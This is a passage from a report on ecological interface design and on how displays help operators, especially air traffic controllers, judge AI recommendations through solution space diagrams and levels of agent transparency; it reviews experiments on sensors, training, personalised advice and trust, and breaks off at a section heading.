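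An ecological display can lose its advantage when sensors are missing. Reising and Sanderson compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram when the plant had either a full set of instruments or only the minimum. On average, diagnosis was best with the ecological display and full instrumentation. With minimal instrumentation, performance fell much further for people using the ecological display than for those using the diagram. They ended up slightly worse than the diagram users, though the difference was not statistically significant.

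*The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (Reising, 1999) helps explain the drop. In a simulated pasteurisation plant, the ecological display helped people diagnose faults when each important quantity had its own sensor. When the computer had to calculate those quantities from sensors elsewhere, the display still helped people detect problems and reason about them, but their diagnoses were less accurate.

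In DURESS, for example, suppose the main pipe of stream A carries 10 litres a second and a sensor shows that 4 go to reservoir 2. The branch to reservoir 1 has no sensor, so the computer calculates its flow as the remaining 6, which makes the flows in stream A add up even if the branch is leaking. If it is leaking 1 litre a second, only 5 reach the reservoir. The display still shows an inflow of 6, and because the level is not rising as it should, the reservoir appears to be leaking. The operator correctly concludes that water is escaping but looks for the leak in the wrong place.

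Sensor failures did not seem to harm steady control in Reising's experiment, whichever display people used. The risk is therefore greatest in diagnosis, the main reason for building an ecological display. These results measure performance, not trust, so they do not show whether people believed the display too readily or had no way of knowing it was wrong.

A project should decide which sensors it needs before paying for graphics, and count any extra sensors as part of the cost of the display. If the plant cannot add them, the display should at least mark which values are calculated and from what.

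### Learning the system or leaning on the picture

An ecological display makes the relations in a system visible, so people might learn those relations by using it. They might instead learn only to respond to the picture, and struggle when it is unavailable. Borst and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested this with 16 aerospace students learning to keep simulated aircraft apart.

All the students learned five rules that experienced controllers use. For example, when two aircraft are on crossing paths at different speeds, the controller should turn the slower one behind the faster one. This usually solves the problem with one small turn and little further monitoring.

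Half the students also trained with an ecological diagram. It shows the speeds and headings available to an aircraft, with a triangular zone marking those that would lead to a conflict with another aircraft. In a crossing conflict, the diagram shows more free space on the side that takes the slower aircraft behind the faster one, so students can see why the rule works.

The researchers removed the diagram in the second training session, two days after the first. Both groups then practised on the ordinary radar display before taking the test. The researchers excluded one student from each group because their results were very unusual, leaving seven in each.

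Every student kept the aircraft safely apart, and the groups did not differ significantly in how well they recognised and solved conflicts. But in four of the five test scenes, aircraft controlled by the students who had trained with the diagram flew significantly less extra distance. The researchers also asked everyone to think aloud, and the diagram group began by weighing possible solutions against their wider goals in 11 of 35 trials, compared with 4 of 35 in the other group.

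In two scenes, students had to depart from a rule because a third aircraft was in the way. When the aircraft met at right angles, three of the seven students trained without the diagram chose the wrong aircraft to turn, compared with one of the seven trained with it. When the aircraft met head-on, one student in each group made this mistake. The numbers are too small to establish a difference between the groups.

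The diagram group also tended to respond more slowly. They may have been considering more goals, but Borst and colleagues cannot rule out that losing the diagram confused them. The test took place soon after training, so it cannot show what would happen after years of use.

The diagram can also encourage lazy habits. A student can solve a conflict by moving the aircraft's speed line anywhere outside the triangle, without asking why the triangle is there. This keeps the aircraft apart but may send the slower one in front of the faster one. Borst and colleagues taught the rules together with the diagram partly to discourage such use, which had led to shallow learning in the six-month DURESS study. Operators who may lose an ecological display need the same kind of teaching, and regular practice without it.

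### What critics say

Many of the experiments are small. An experiment with six crews or two groups of seven students can detect a large effect but can easily miss a moderate one. This weakens the negative results as well as the positive ones. The Delft experiment, for instance, does not rule out that the diagram had an effect on solving conflicts.

Critics also object that students are poor substitutes for operators. This is true of much of the work on DURESS, air traffic control and helicopter landing, but researchers have tested professionals too. Besides the nuclear, petrochemical and hospital studies, *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control* reports an experiment in which experienced army officers used an ecological display and an experimental version of an existing display in simulated tactical operations. The seven measures included how well the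 officers could report on friendly and enemy forces, and the results significantly favoured the ecological display on six of them.

Some comparisons were unfair to the conventional display, a problem Andrade and colleagues found repeatedly in the medical studies. The strip charts in Effken's first experiment did not look like a normal patient monitor and used unfamiliar labels such as "resistance" and "ventricle". When Blike and colleagues tested another graphical display, every anaesthetist used the conventional version first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In a third study, the control group had to switch between four screens to find information that would have been visible all at once in a real operating theatre. The Halden experiment is more convincing because it included an improved version of the conventional display.

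Ecological displays may help only because they contain more information. Vicente's first experiment cannot settle this, which is arguably not a flaw, since adding the functional levels is part of the method. But the answer matters to anyone with a limited budget, because if the information accounts for most of the benefit, it might be enough to add a few calculated values to the existing screens.

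Some evidence suggests that a display's form matters too. The heat-cycle display described earlier improved diagnosis even though its information came from the same instruments as the separate meters. *Benefits of Ecological Interfaces Under Equivalent Sensor Sets* (Jamieson, Ma and St-Cyr, 2020) examined the related question of how ecological displays compare with others when both have equivalent sensors. A project team can check whether form matters for its own system by building a simple version that shows the missing values as numbers and including it in the first round of tests.

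The experiments measure how people perform with a finished display, but they provide little information about the time spent on analysis, graphics and training, which a buyer has to weigh against any improvement. Small changes to an existing display can sometimes help considerably. Andrade and colleagues describe a study by Tappan and colleagues in which 22 anaesthetists used an ordinary patient monitor with one addition, a triangle that grew as a change in a reading became more likely. They missed 11.2% of changes with the triangle and 18.8% without it, and noticed changes about 14 seconds sooner on average. The study tested whether they spotted changes, not whether they could explain them, so it does not replace the evidence on diagnosis.

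Industry has been slow to adopt the method. In 2008 Lau and colleagues wrote that the nuclear industry had not widely adopted it, partly because realistic studies were scarce. Habit and regulation also slow adoption. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that cockpit instruments and pilot training are so standardised that a new display must at first supplement the old ones.

Users may also reject a display that helps them. Anaesthesia residents read a patient's condition faster and more accurately from a polygon than from numbers. A commercial machine already offered the polygon, but the next model omitted it because very few customers used it. Sixteen intensive care nurses made faster and more accurate decisions with two new displays that they could read from across the room than with conventional equipment, but nine of them preferred the conventional equipment. Slow adoption is therefore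 weak evidence that the displays do not work, though it is a good reason to involve users early.

Reviews of the field do not settle the argument, partly because the label covers many different things. McIlroy and Stanton documented this variety and asked researchers to report more clearly how they had applied or adapted the method. Bennett and Flach judge the approach favourably for work governed by physical laws, but note that few studies have looked at displays that use hearing or other senses besides sight.

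In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) discuss usability concerns and misconceptions that arose partly in their own projects. They expect the word "ecological" to become redundant as designers concentrate on helping people think productively about a problem. That focus also makes sense for a buyer, because a good record for the method as a whole doesn't guarantee that a particular display is good.

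### Conditions for and against

The evidence suggests asking the following questions before starting a project.

| Question | An ecological display is more promising if | A simpler display is more promising if |
|---|---|---|
| Which events are most dangerous? | Operators must notice and diagnose faults nobody foresaw | Known faults dominate and good procedures exist |
| How well do designers understand the system? | They know the main constraints and can check them | The constraints are unknown or disputed |
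| Are there enough sensors? | The important quantities have their own reliable sensors | The computer would have to infer them from a few distant readings |
| Who will use the display? | People who understand the underlying process and use the display every day | Occasional users, or staff with little time for training |
| Who diagnoses faults? | The operators themselves, while the system is running | Somebody else, after the system has reached a safe state |
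| What is wrong with the present display? | It hides how the parts of the system affect one another | People overlook changes that a small visual cue could point out |

Inadequate sensors alone can rule out an ecological display, at least until the plant has better instruments. The other considerations are matters of degree. An ecological display may still be worth building for a plant with excellent procedures if an unforeseen fault could be catastrophic, even though operators would seldom need it.

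A project can introduce ecological displays in one part of a plant first. The Halden team designed them for one side of the plant and used conventional displays for the rest, and a working plant would probably introduce them the same way. It makes sense to start with the subsystem where operators find it hardest to see what is going on, and to keep task-based screens for start-up and other routine procedures. If the ecological display does no better in that subsystem than an improved conventional one, there is little reason to extend it to the rest of the plant.

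## Showing an AI recommendation against the options the situation allows

An AI agent advises an air traffic controller to turn a northbound aircraft 15 degrees to the right. If the advice is wrong, the agent's explanation may rest on the same mistake, so the controller has to check the turn against the traffic.

The ecological approach is to draw the set of actions that would work, which researchers call the solution space, and mark the recommendation inside it. An air traffic controller can then see whether a recommended turn would keep the aircraft apart, how much margin it would leave, and what else would work. Researchers have tested this mostly in air traffic control, where the main options are headings and speeds, which are easy to draw.

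### Building the solution space diagram

The solution space diagram is the display of headings and speeds that the Delft students trained with. *Ecological interface design: supporting fault diagnosis of automated advice* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) explains how the diagram is constructed.

Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart when they are at the same altitude. Suppose aircraft A is flying north at 480 knots. Aircraft B is 40 nautical miles to the north-east, flying west at the same speed and altitude. If neither turns, they will collide in about three and a half minutes.

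1. Draw A's velocity as an arrow, with its direction showing the heading and its length the speed. Around its starting point, draw one ring for A's lowest speed and another for its highest. This is the speed envelope, and every heading and speed A can fly is a point between the rings.
2. Find the conflict zone. Treat B as if it were standing still inside a circle with a radius of 5 miles, so that A approaches at the difference between their velocities. The two lines from A that just touch the circle form a wedge. If A's velocity relative to B points into the wedge, the aircraft will come too close.
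3. Shift the wedge by B's velocity, so that its tip lies at the end of B's own velocity arrow. The wedge now covers the actual headings and speeds that would take A within 5 miles of B.
4. Repeat this for every other aircraft nearby. Whatever remains uncovered between the rings is the safe region.
5. Draw the advised heading and speed as a second arrow. If it ends in the safe region, the advice resolves the conflict.

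The angle between the middle of the wedge and either edge is arcsin(5/d), where d is the distance between the aircraft in nautical miles. It is about 7 degrees at 40 miles and 14 degrees at 20, so a nearby aircraft blocks more options than a distant one.

In the example, A's arrow ends in the middle of B's wedge. Because the aircraft fly at equal speeds and at right angles, turning A changes the direction of its relative velocity by half as much. A therefore has to turn slightly more than 14 degrees, either right to pass behind B or left to pass in front. If the controller waits until the aircraft are 20 miles apart, less than two minutes later, A has to turn 29 degrees. Slowing A would work only if it lost more than 100 knots, which would probably take it outside its speed envelope.

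The advised 15-degree turn is only just safe. The aircraft would pass 5.2 miles apart, compared with 6.9 miles after a 20-degree turn and 10.4 after a 30-degree turn, ignoring the time A takes to turn. With the diagram, the controller chooses the margin.

*Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes two other ways to display the options. One display marks conflict zones along the planned track. The other shades the places on the map where a controller could safely add one waypoint to a route. This second display suits rerouting better than the solution space diagram, which deals with an immediate change of heading or speed.

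In March 2024, the control centre at Maastricht, which supervises up to 5,500 flights a day, introduced LORD, a version of the solution space diagram that is now in daily use. According to TU Delft, whose research the tool builds on, the centre's earlier software identified possible conflicts, but controllers had to come up with the solutions themselves.

The method also works outside aviation. Suppose each feedwater stream in DURESS can supply at most 10 litres a second, and the two reservoirs together need 17. Stream A then has to supply between 7 and 10, which the display can show as a band on a scale. If an AI agent recommends 7, the operator can see that this would work but would leave stream B at its limit.

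### When the advice and the diagram share an error

An unsafe recommendation can look sound on the diagram if both are based on the same faulty data. Aircraft broadcast their own positions, and field studies have found errors of up to 7.5 miles in these broadcasts. Suppose B's broadcast position lags 7.5 miles behind its true one. The diagram would show A passing B at a distance of 5.3 miles, although the two are on a collision course. An AI agent using the same data would recommend keeping A on its course, and the diagram would make this look safe.

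Ground radar can reveal the error because it measures B's position independently. The wedge points roughly towards the aircraft that causes it, so here it would point about 7 degrees away from B's radar symbol. Borst and colleagues calculate that beyond about 50 miles such a mismatch is too small to see.

Their experiment tested whether clearer means-ends links between the wedges and the radar symbols would help people notice. The participants were 16 students and staff members at Delft who knew the diagram but had no professional experience of air traffic control. They supervised about 11 aircraft at a time, all at one altitude. They had 30 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation, and the system then carried it out unless they had rejected it. In half of the measured scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind its true one, which made three of the four recommendations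 wrong.

Eight participants had to match wedges to aircraft by eye. For the other eight, clicking on a wedge highlighted its aircraft, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its wedge. In the more complex traffic, the group with highlighting was significantly better at diagnosing the fault (p = 0.046), which meant identifying the aircraft and explaining what was wrong with its position. The groups did not differ significantly in the simpler traffic. Because the groups were small and the researchers tested many measures, the finding for complex traffic needs to be replicated.

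Better diagnosis did not lead to significantly more rejections of wrong advice. Participants in both groups often accepted it, and one in each group never rejected any. This was partly because the simulator let people steer an aircraft only after it had received a recommendation. Ten of the 16 participants used the "accept" and "reject" buttons mainly to gain control, often accepting the advice and then changing the course themselves. The "accept" button was also above the "reject" button, which may have encouraged acceptance. Acceptances were therefore a poor measure of whether people had spotted the fault.

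Some participants noticed a mismatch but thought it meant the aircraft was off to one side of its reported track, which would make the advice inefficient but still safe. They accepted the advice, adjusted it, and later had to make further corrections because they had missed the real error.

Faults increased participants' reported workload, but highlighting had no significant effect on it. Highlighting also didn't save time. In the simple scenario with a fault, participants who had highlighting opened more diagrams and took longer to respond. Participants answered every recommendation within 30 seconds, so the experiment can't show what happens when people let advice take effect by default.

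Borst and colleagues see a dilemma in these results. A display of all the workable options helps people judge advice, but it also gives them more reasons to prefer something else. For example, the group with highlighting tended to make more use of speed changes. An organisation that wants operators to follow the advice almost every time may not want to show them every alternative, but operators need to be able to see the alternatives if the organisation holds them responsible for the outcome.

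### Why controllers reject their own solutions

One way to reduce disagreement is to recommend the solution that the particular person would have chosen. How closely an agent's solution matches that choice is called strategic conformance. The MUFASA research project tested it with 16 controllers by disguising their own earlier solutions as computer advice. The controllers accepted these solutions more often, and responded to them faster, than solutions that differed from their own, but they still rejected their own solutions in 25% of cases.

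*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) tested whether controllers might not accept automation because they were inconsistent, biased against machine advice, or hampered by the display.

To measure consistency, researchers had 14 controllers and trainees solve the same right-angle conflict four times, with other scenarios in between. Seven always steered their chosen aircraft behind the other one, four always steered it in front, and three did each twice. Whether a participant counted as consistent depended on how the researchers defined a solution, because someone who always passed behind might turn aircraft A on one occasion and aircraft B on the next.

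In a test for bias, five experienced controllers were told that advice came either from a human controller or from automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 recommendations, so the experiment could not reveal a difference in acceptance. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and more like their own, but only four people's answers were available. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

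Nine trainees used either the full diagram or a simpler band that showed the safe headings at one speed. They accepted 26 of 36 recommendations, with no difference between the displays. They found the reason for a solution easier to understand with the full diagram, but they also found that diagram more cluttered.

The most plausible explanation is that people don't always solve the same problem the same way, or that the earlier project was wrong about what was consistent in their solutions. The experiment was too small to rule out bias against machines. A team that sees users rejecting good advice should therefore check how consistent those users are before blaming distrust.

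### What MAHALO found about matching and transparency

The MAHALO project compared personalised advice with more transparent advice in simulations with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. The results appeared in 2022, and *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes the simulations.

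Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without advice. The researchers used these solutions to prepare personal advice, which matched each controller's own habits, and group advice, which matched those of the group. They also prepared optimised advice, designed for safe separation with little deviation from the planned route, regardless of preferences.

Four to six weeks later, the controllers received all three kinds of advice with three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed only a line for the advised heading. The middle level added the solution space diagram, and the highest also added a written explanation that included the system's target distance between the aircraft. Each controller saw all nine combinations in two conflict scenarios, making 18 runs.

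| Simulation | Which advice controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | Optimised |
| Italy, scenario B | No overall difference; it varied with the level of transparency |
| Sweden, scenario A | Personal and optimised, ahead of group |
| Sweden, scenario B | Personal and group, ahead of optimised |

Personal advice therefore did not always do better. One reason may be that it was not closely tailored to each controller. The researchers had too little data to train reliable individual machine-learning models, so they built the personal advice from patterns in six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions. The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and aimed for a separation of about 7 miles, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for more than 10.

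The controllers' preferred separation distance seems to explain more. The researchers divided the controllers by how close their usual margin was to the one in the optimised advice. In Italian scenario B, with the highest transparency, the typical controller in the closer group left the advised separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.6 miles. In Swedish scenario B, the changes were 1.1 and 3.2 miles. The researchers chose this split after noticing a pattern in the first set of data, and they made many comparisons, so the finding is promising but still needs a separate test.

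Transparency had no significant overall effect. In Italian scenario B, as the display gave more detail, agreement rose for group advice but fell for personal and optimised advice. Westin and colleagues suggest that details about the intended separation help controllers notice when they would have chosen a different margin. If so, lower agreement can mean that the display is helping controllers see such differences, and acceptance is the wrong measure of whether transparency works.

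The project's guidelines go further than this evidence. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) concludes that transparency is not required as long as the system is doing the right thing. But controllers need transparency partly to check whether the system is doing the right thing. MAHALO varied how well the advice matched people's preferences and did not test whether they could catch faulty advice. Personalised advice could make faulty advice harder to catch, since it may reproduce the user's own mistakes.

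Personalised advice may also complicate handovers, because the incoming controller has to understand the previous controller's plan. A reasonable compromise, which Westin and colleagues suggest exploring, is to let each controller set a preferred separation within safe limits while the system optimises the rest.

### One answer, several answers or none

An AI agent can recommend one action, rank several, criticise the user's own plan, or show only which actions are possible and leave the choice to the user. Experiments have compared only some of these forms, so the table below is based partly on judgement.

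| Form of advice | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Urgent decisions with a clear measure of success | The user may not look for anything better |
| Ranked options | Decisions with a few good answers that have different costs | The order depends on a measure the user may not share, and all the options may rest on the same bad data |
| Critique of the user's plan | Experienced users who have time to form a plan first | It offers little to someone who has no plan, and may come too late |
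| Option space alone | Trained users who must stay involved, and problems with a few constraints that are easy to draw | The user has to do the searching and may choose an inefficient solution |

One display can combine these forms by marking a single recommendation in the option space, so that users can accept it quickly and still see the alternatives. In the second MAHALO simulation, controllers could also adjust the advised turn, change it to a different manoeuvre, or reject it and work with the other aircraft. Cocchioni and colleagues report that controllers generally appreciated this freedom, and argue that it is worth having even if someone sometimes makes an optimal solution slightly worse.

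When time is short, controllers generally want any workable solution, and the MAHALO guidelines suggest that showing the advised action and the separation it aims for may be enough. They also recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do. A critique comes after that decision, so it fits better when there is time to change the plan.

The related ARTIMATION project, with 11 controllers and 10 students, compared a single solution with a heat map of many possible solutions and a step-by-step account of the proposed one. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that the experts doubted the visualisations would improve performance in resolving conflicts, and that participants thought they would be more useful for planning. Some rejected valid solutions simply because they would have solved the problem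 differently.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a display that shows the agent's reasoning only on request. By default, controllers would see the planned paths of all aircraft, the instructions ready to send, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. They could check that the paths stayed apart without studying the reasoning. This would keep the screen simple, but a controller who disliked a path would still have to work out the alternatives.

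The choice also depends on who should decide. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, a European plan for air traffic management, describes three roles. In the first, automation shows all the feasible options and the human decides. In the second, the human evaluates one optimal solution and improves it where necessary. In the third, the human decides which tasks or situations to leave to automation. A 2025 Delft thesis, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, examines one such division, in which each flight goes to either a controller or the automation.

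### Trying the option space without advice

In *Design and Evaluation of a Visual Interface for an Approach Control Merging Task*, Bakker, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) tested a display that shows controllers their options without recommending one. It helps them merge aircraft arriving at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport from the south. When a controller selects an aircraft, coloured areas on the map show where it could turn towards the merging point. Red means it would arrive less than 5 miles from another aircraft, and amber means between 5 and 7 miles. An arc marks the last place where the aircraft can start descending and still arrive at the right altitude.

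Eight people who had taken a five-day course in air traffic control used this display and an ordinary one in 12-minute scenarios. Aircraft arrived too high 13 times with the ordinary display and once with the new one, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four scenarios. The arc, which shows one simple constraint, seems to have produced the main benefit, and participants said it was easy to understand and needed no extra training.

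The rest of the display had mixed effects. Participants gave fewer instructions in the harder scenarios, but the difference was not significant, and their workload did not clearly change. Aircraft came too close four times with the ordinary display and twice with the new one, which is too few to compare. Some participants deliberately let aircraft get closer together because they could see exactly where the limit was. That leaves less margin for unexpected events, so a display should mark a buffer, as the amber area does, and training should discourage people from using it up.

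Two professional controllers who tried the display were positive overall but worried about clutter. They liked the circles around aircraft and the guidance on merging, but described a line showing how one aircraft would move relative to another as "too abstract".

Delft researchers are extending this kind of work to other parts of the airspace. *Visual Interface for Time-Based Separation in Approach Air Traffic Control* (Dirkzwager, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) deals with spacing aircraft by time as they approach an airport.

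### Options that do not fit on the diagram

A flat diagram can plot two quantities, such as heading and speed. Controllers can also change altitude, so an aircraft with no safe heading at its present level may have plenty of safe headings 1,000 feet higher. *Design of a Co-Planar Airborne Separation Display*, by Ellerbroek, Brantegem and colleagues, describes a display that shows pilots their speed, heading and altitude options in two flat views of the same space. Each view still has to leave something out or hold it constant, and the user needs to know what that is.

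Showing the options is harder in other domains. DURESS has ten controls, and no single picture can show every workable combination of their settings. A designer can show the few quantities that the recommendation would change, hold the rest at their current values, and let the operator alter those fixed values to see how the options change. The operator can then check a particular recommendation, but the picture may leave out a better solution.

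Long plans are also difficult to show, because the usual displays handle one added waypoint, while an AI agent may propose several. Zou and colleagues have built a route planner that calculates a new solution space at each turning point and records the branches it searched. Its fastest version took 3.2 milliseconds on average to find a route in a simulated Dutch sector, which is fast enough to update the display while a controller tries alternatives. The researchers have not yet tested whether controllers find its routes easier to understand.

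Sometimes the AI uses information that the diagram omits. The solution space diagram is drawn as if B will keep its present heading and speed. If the AI has data showing that B is about to turn, it may recommend a heading that appears to lie inside the conflict zone, and a careful controller would reject good advice. The best remedy is usually to add the missing constraint to the display, in this case by drawing the zone from B's planned route.

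Some constraints, such as the size of the grid an algorithm searches or the way it weighs costs, come from the algorithm rather than the traffic. Berning (2021), in *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, added such constraints to an ecological rerouting display. In a test with ten participants, those who saw more of these constraints understood the algorithm's decisions better. The test used static traffic situations, so it gives little indication of whether people could use the extra information under time pressure.

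Zou and colleagues build the planner and the display from the same constraints, which avoids many apparent contradictions between them. But any error in those constraints will affect both, so an independent source, such as the radar symbols, has to stay visible.

People also need training to use these displays. In the test of the merging display, an aircraft sometimes appeared without warning, and one participant said there was "no time to use the tools". Bakker and colleagues recommend much longer training, and hour-long scenarios instead of 12-minute ones.

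Practice should cover how to check advice as well as how to read the diagram. In the 2017 experiment, the quickest way to check advice was to click on the wedges nearest the advised heading, see which aircraft they belonged to, and compare their positions with the radar. The researchers did not teach this method, to avoid influencing the results, and only three of the eight people with highlighting discovered it. Two of those three rejected most of the wrong advice.

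## Choosing how much of the AI's rationale and uncertainty to show

The solution space diagram lets a controller judge a recommendation without knowing how the AI agent arrived at it. An interface can also show the agent's goals, reasons, confidence and predictions. This is possible even when there are too many options to draw, and it can reveal information the agent used that the diagram leaves out. But the user then has to decide whether to believe the agent's account of itself.

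### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is how much an interface shows about what an agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the most widely used model of transparency in 2014, basing it on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the model's levels and reviews the experiments on them.

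Suppose reservoir 1 in DURESS is losing water, and an AI agent recommends bringing in more from stream B. The display could add information level by level:

| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goal, plan and current state | "Goal: keep enough water in reservoir 1. Raise the flow from stream B from 2 to 5 litres a second." |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | "Reservoir 1 receives 5 litres a second and supplies 8. Stream A is at its limit. Stream B can supply 4 more." |
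| 3 | Its predictions and their uncertainty | "The level should stop falling within 20 seconds. Stream B will have 1 litre a second to spare. It is uncertain whether demand will rise again." |

An operator can check most of this against the plant display. The funnel shows 5 litres coming in and 8 going out, so 3 more would balance the reservoir. An operator who knows that a technician has just repaired pump A can also see from the second level that the agent is using an outdated assumption. Chen and colleagues later extended the model so that information flows both ways, which would let the operator tell the agent to drop that assumption.

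A display need not show all the levels at once. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, notes Chen's suggestion that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. None of the five studies in Bhaskara's review had tested this.

### Planning for unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) provides the clearest evidence that transparency improves decisions. Students supervised unmanned vehicles on military missions. An agent recommended one of two plans, and the students could accept it or choose the other.

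Every student saw the basic plan. A second version of the display added reasons based on factors such as speed and coverage. A third version added statements of uncertainty, such as not knowing how fog would affect speed. The percentages below come from Bhaskara, with the first row calculated from the reported increases.

| Information shown | Accepted a correct recommendation | Rejected a wrong recommendation |
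|---|---|---|
| Plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Reasons helped students accept good plans and reject bad ones. Statements of uncertainty helped mainly with rejecting bad ones, probably because they showed where a plan might fail. Students took no longer to decide and reported no more workload. They trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the plan alone. Even with the fullest display, they accepted about one in five bad plans.

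The experiment's conditions favored transparency more than real work would. The agent sometimes recommended the wrong plan, but the information supporting its recommendations was always accurate, so a careful reader could find the mistake. In real work, an agent that has misread a sensor will probably repeat the error in its reasons, which would make the mistake harder to find.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface that separated predictions from uncertainty. Students again performed best with everything on the screen, but they took significantly longer to respond. They also gave the version with uncertainty the lowest usability score, though Bhaskara notes that the early report of this study omitted the statistics needed to judge the difference.

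### Higher trust without better decisions

In experiments by Wright and colleagues, people guided a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead. A third group saw all of this and the age of the report the reason came from.

In the first experiment, participants knew little about the alternative route. Those who saw the agent's reason but not the age of the report accepted the fewest wrong recommendations, but also reported the least trust in the agent. Showing the age of the report as well removed most of this reduction in errors, yet the group that saw it reported the most trust.

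The age of a fog report matters because the fog may have cleared, but participants had no clear way to tell what an hour's delay meant. A designer could replace the number with what it implies, such as "this report may be out of date", although the experiment did not test such wording.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and seeing the agent's reasons made little difference overall. However, people who rated themselves as prone to complacency did worse when they saw the reasons. The small overall effect somewhat supports showing the work domain first, since the agent's reasons may add less once people can see the situation for themselves.

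In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, people monitored a simulated robot carrying supplies for soldiers. Adding predictions to the display also increased their trust in the robot and helped them understand it and anticipate what it would do, though the effects on understanding were small. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. Participants did not have to accept or reject anything, so the experiment cannot show whether their extra trust was justified.

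### Nuclear operators and the wider evidence

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three full-scope simulator experiments with licensed nuclear crews. The first two dealt with automation of single components, such as controllers and safety interlocks. The displays showed automatic activity next to the equipment it affected, and the system gave spoken messages. Crews responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations and found the work less complex. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

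In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the procedures for a cold start of the whole plant. Two extra displays showed the agent's current step, planned actions and history. They did not improve operators' responses to disturbances or their situation awareness. With the displays, operators detected fewer process deviations and checked the system less often.

The experiments changed both the kind of automation and where its activity appeared, so they cannot show which change affected the results. Operators may have watched the plant less because they were watching the agent's displays. Until a study tests each change on its own, it seems wise to show an agent's action beside the pump or valve it affects and to keep any separate agent display small.

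van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, including the nuclear ones. They found an overall trend in favour of transparency, mostly where people responded to proposals or supervised an agent and could step in. Results were weaker where people only watched. Nine of the studies measured situation awareness, with mixed results. Only two found an increase in workload, and in one of those the likely cause was extra text to read.

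More than half of the studies were military, and 12 of the 17 used participants who were not experts in the work. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The review covers papers published up to January 2021, before conversational AI came into wide use, so it is better evidence about planning aids than about current language models.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, are more critical of Chen's model. They found that designers had put different information at the same level, sometimes within one interface, and judged the evidence for the model's predictions "not compelling". This is a good reason to use the three levels as a checklist, without assuming that the third will work better than the second.

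Later experiments are somewhat more favourable to transparency. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people with a more transparent decision aid used its advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 professional ship navigators with a collision-avoidance agent. According to the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance in this setting but not mental workload.

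### How much to show during the work

Some automation works well without showing anything. Skraaning and colleagues cite electronic stability control, which corrects a skidding car and saves thousands of lives a year. They contrast it with MCAS, a function of the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. In two fatal accidents, the sensor was wrong. The cockpit did not show that MCAS was active, and Boeing had left it out of the flight crew manual, so the pilots struggled against a system they could not identify. If a person may have to take over from an agent, the display should at least show what the agent is doing and which readings it is acting on.

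Professionals often want less explanation than designers expect. Valle, Lema and colleagues, in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, tried two AI tools with Spanish air traffic staff. One tool planned traffic flows a day ahead, and its display could show every step of the calculation. Users thought this would help in training and certification but said they would not consult it during operations. Users of the other tool, which resolved conflicts between aircraft, wanted to see one solution by default, with others available on request.

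Both groups cared more about a solution's effects than about how the AI had reached it. The planners wanted to see the delay saved and the number of flights affected. They already trusted a program for allocating delays because it solved the problem, even though they could not see how it worked.

These are opinions from short trials, and a tool's record of good results does not help users when it first gives a bad one. When the researchers made the conflict tool malfunction, the controllers noticed every time and took over. But they were experienced and could still solve the conflicts themselves, and they worried that years of only monitoring would erode that skill.

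A small piece of evidence also favours showing the consequences of choices. In *The influence of user interface design on task performance and situation awareness*, Jiang and Fang (2020) had 117 students play a game against two computer players that usually copied the student's last choice. A panel showing the history of play did not improve scores, but adding a calculator that predicted the results of different choices improved both scores and situation awareness. The game included no AI advice, and the calculator replaced some of the students' own reasoning, so the finding only suggests what might work in a control room.

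*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) recommends matching the amount of detail to the user's understanding and the demands of the task. People who know a task well can often tell what an agent intends from its actions. A practical default is to show the action, its main consequence and any important doubt, with fuller reasons one click away. The doubt has to be visible by default because users who see nothing wrong have little reason to click.

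### Can the user check the rationale?

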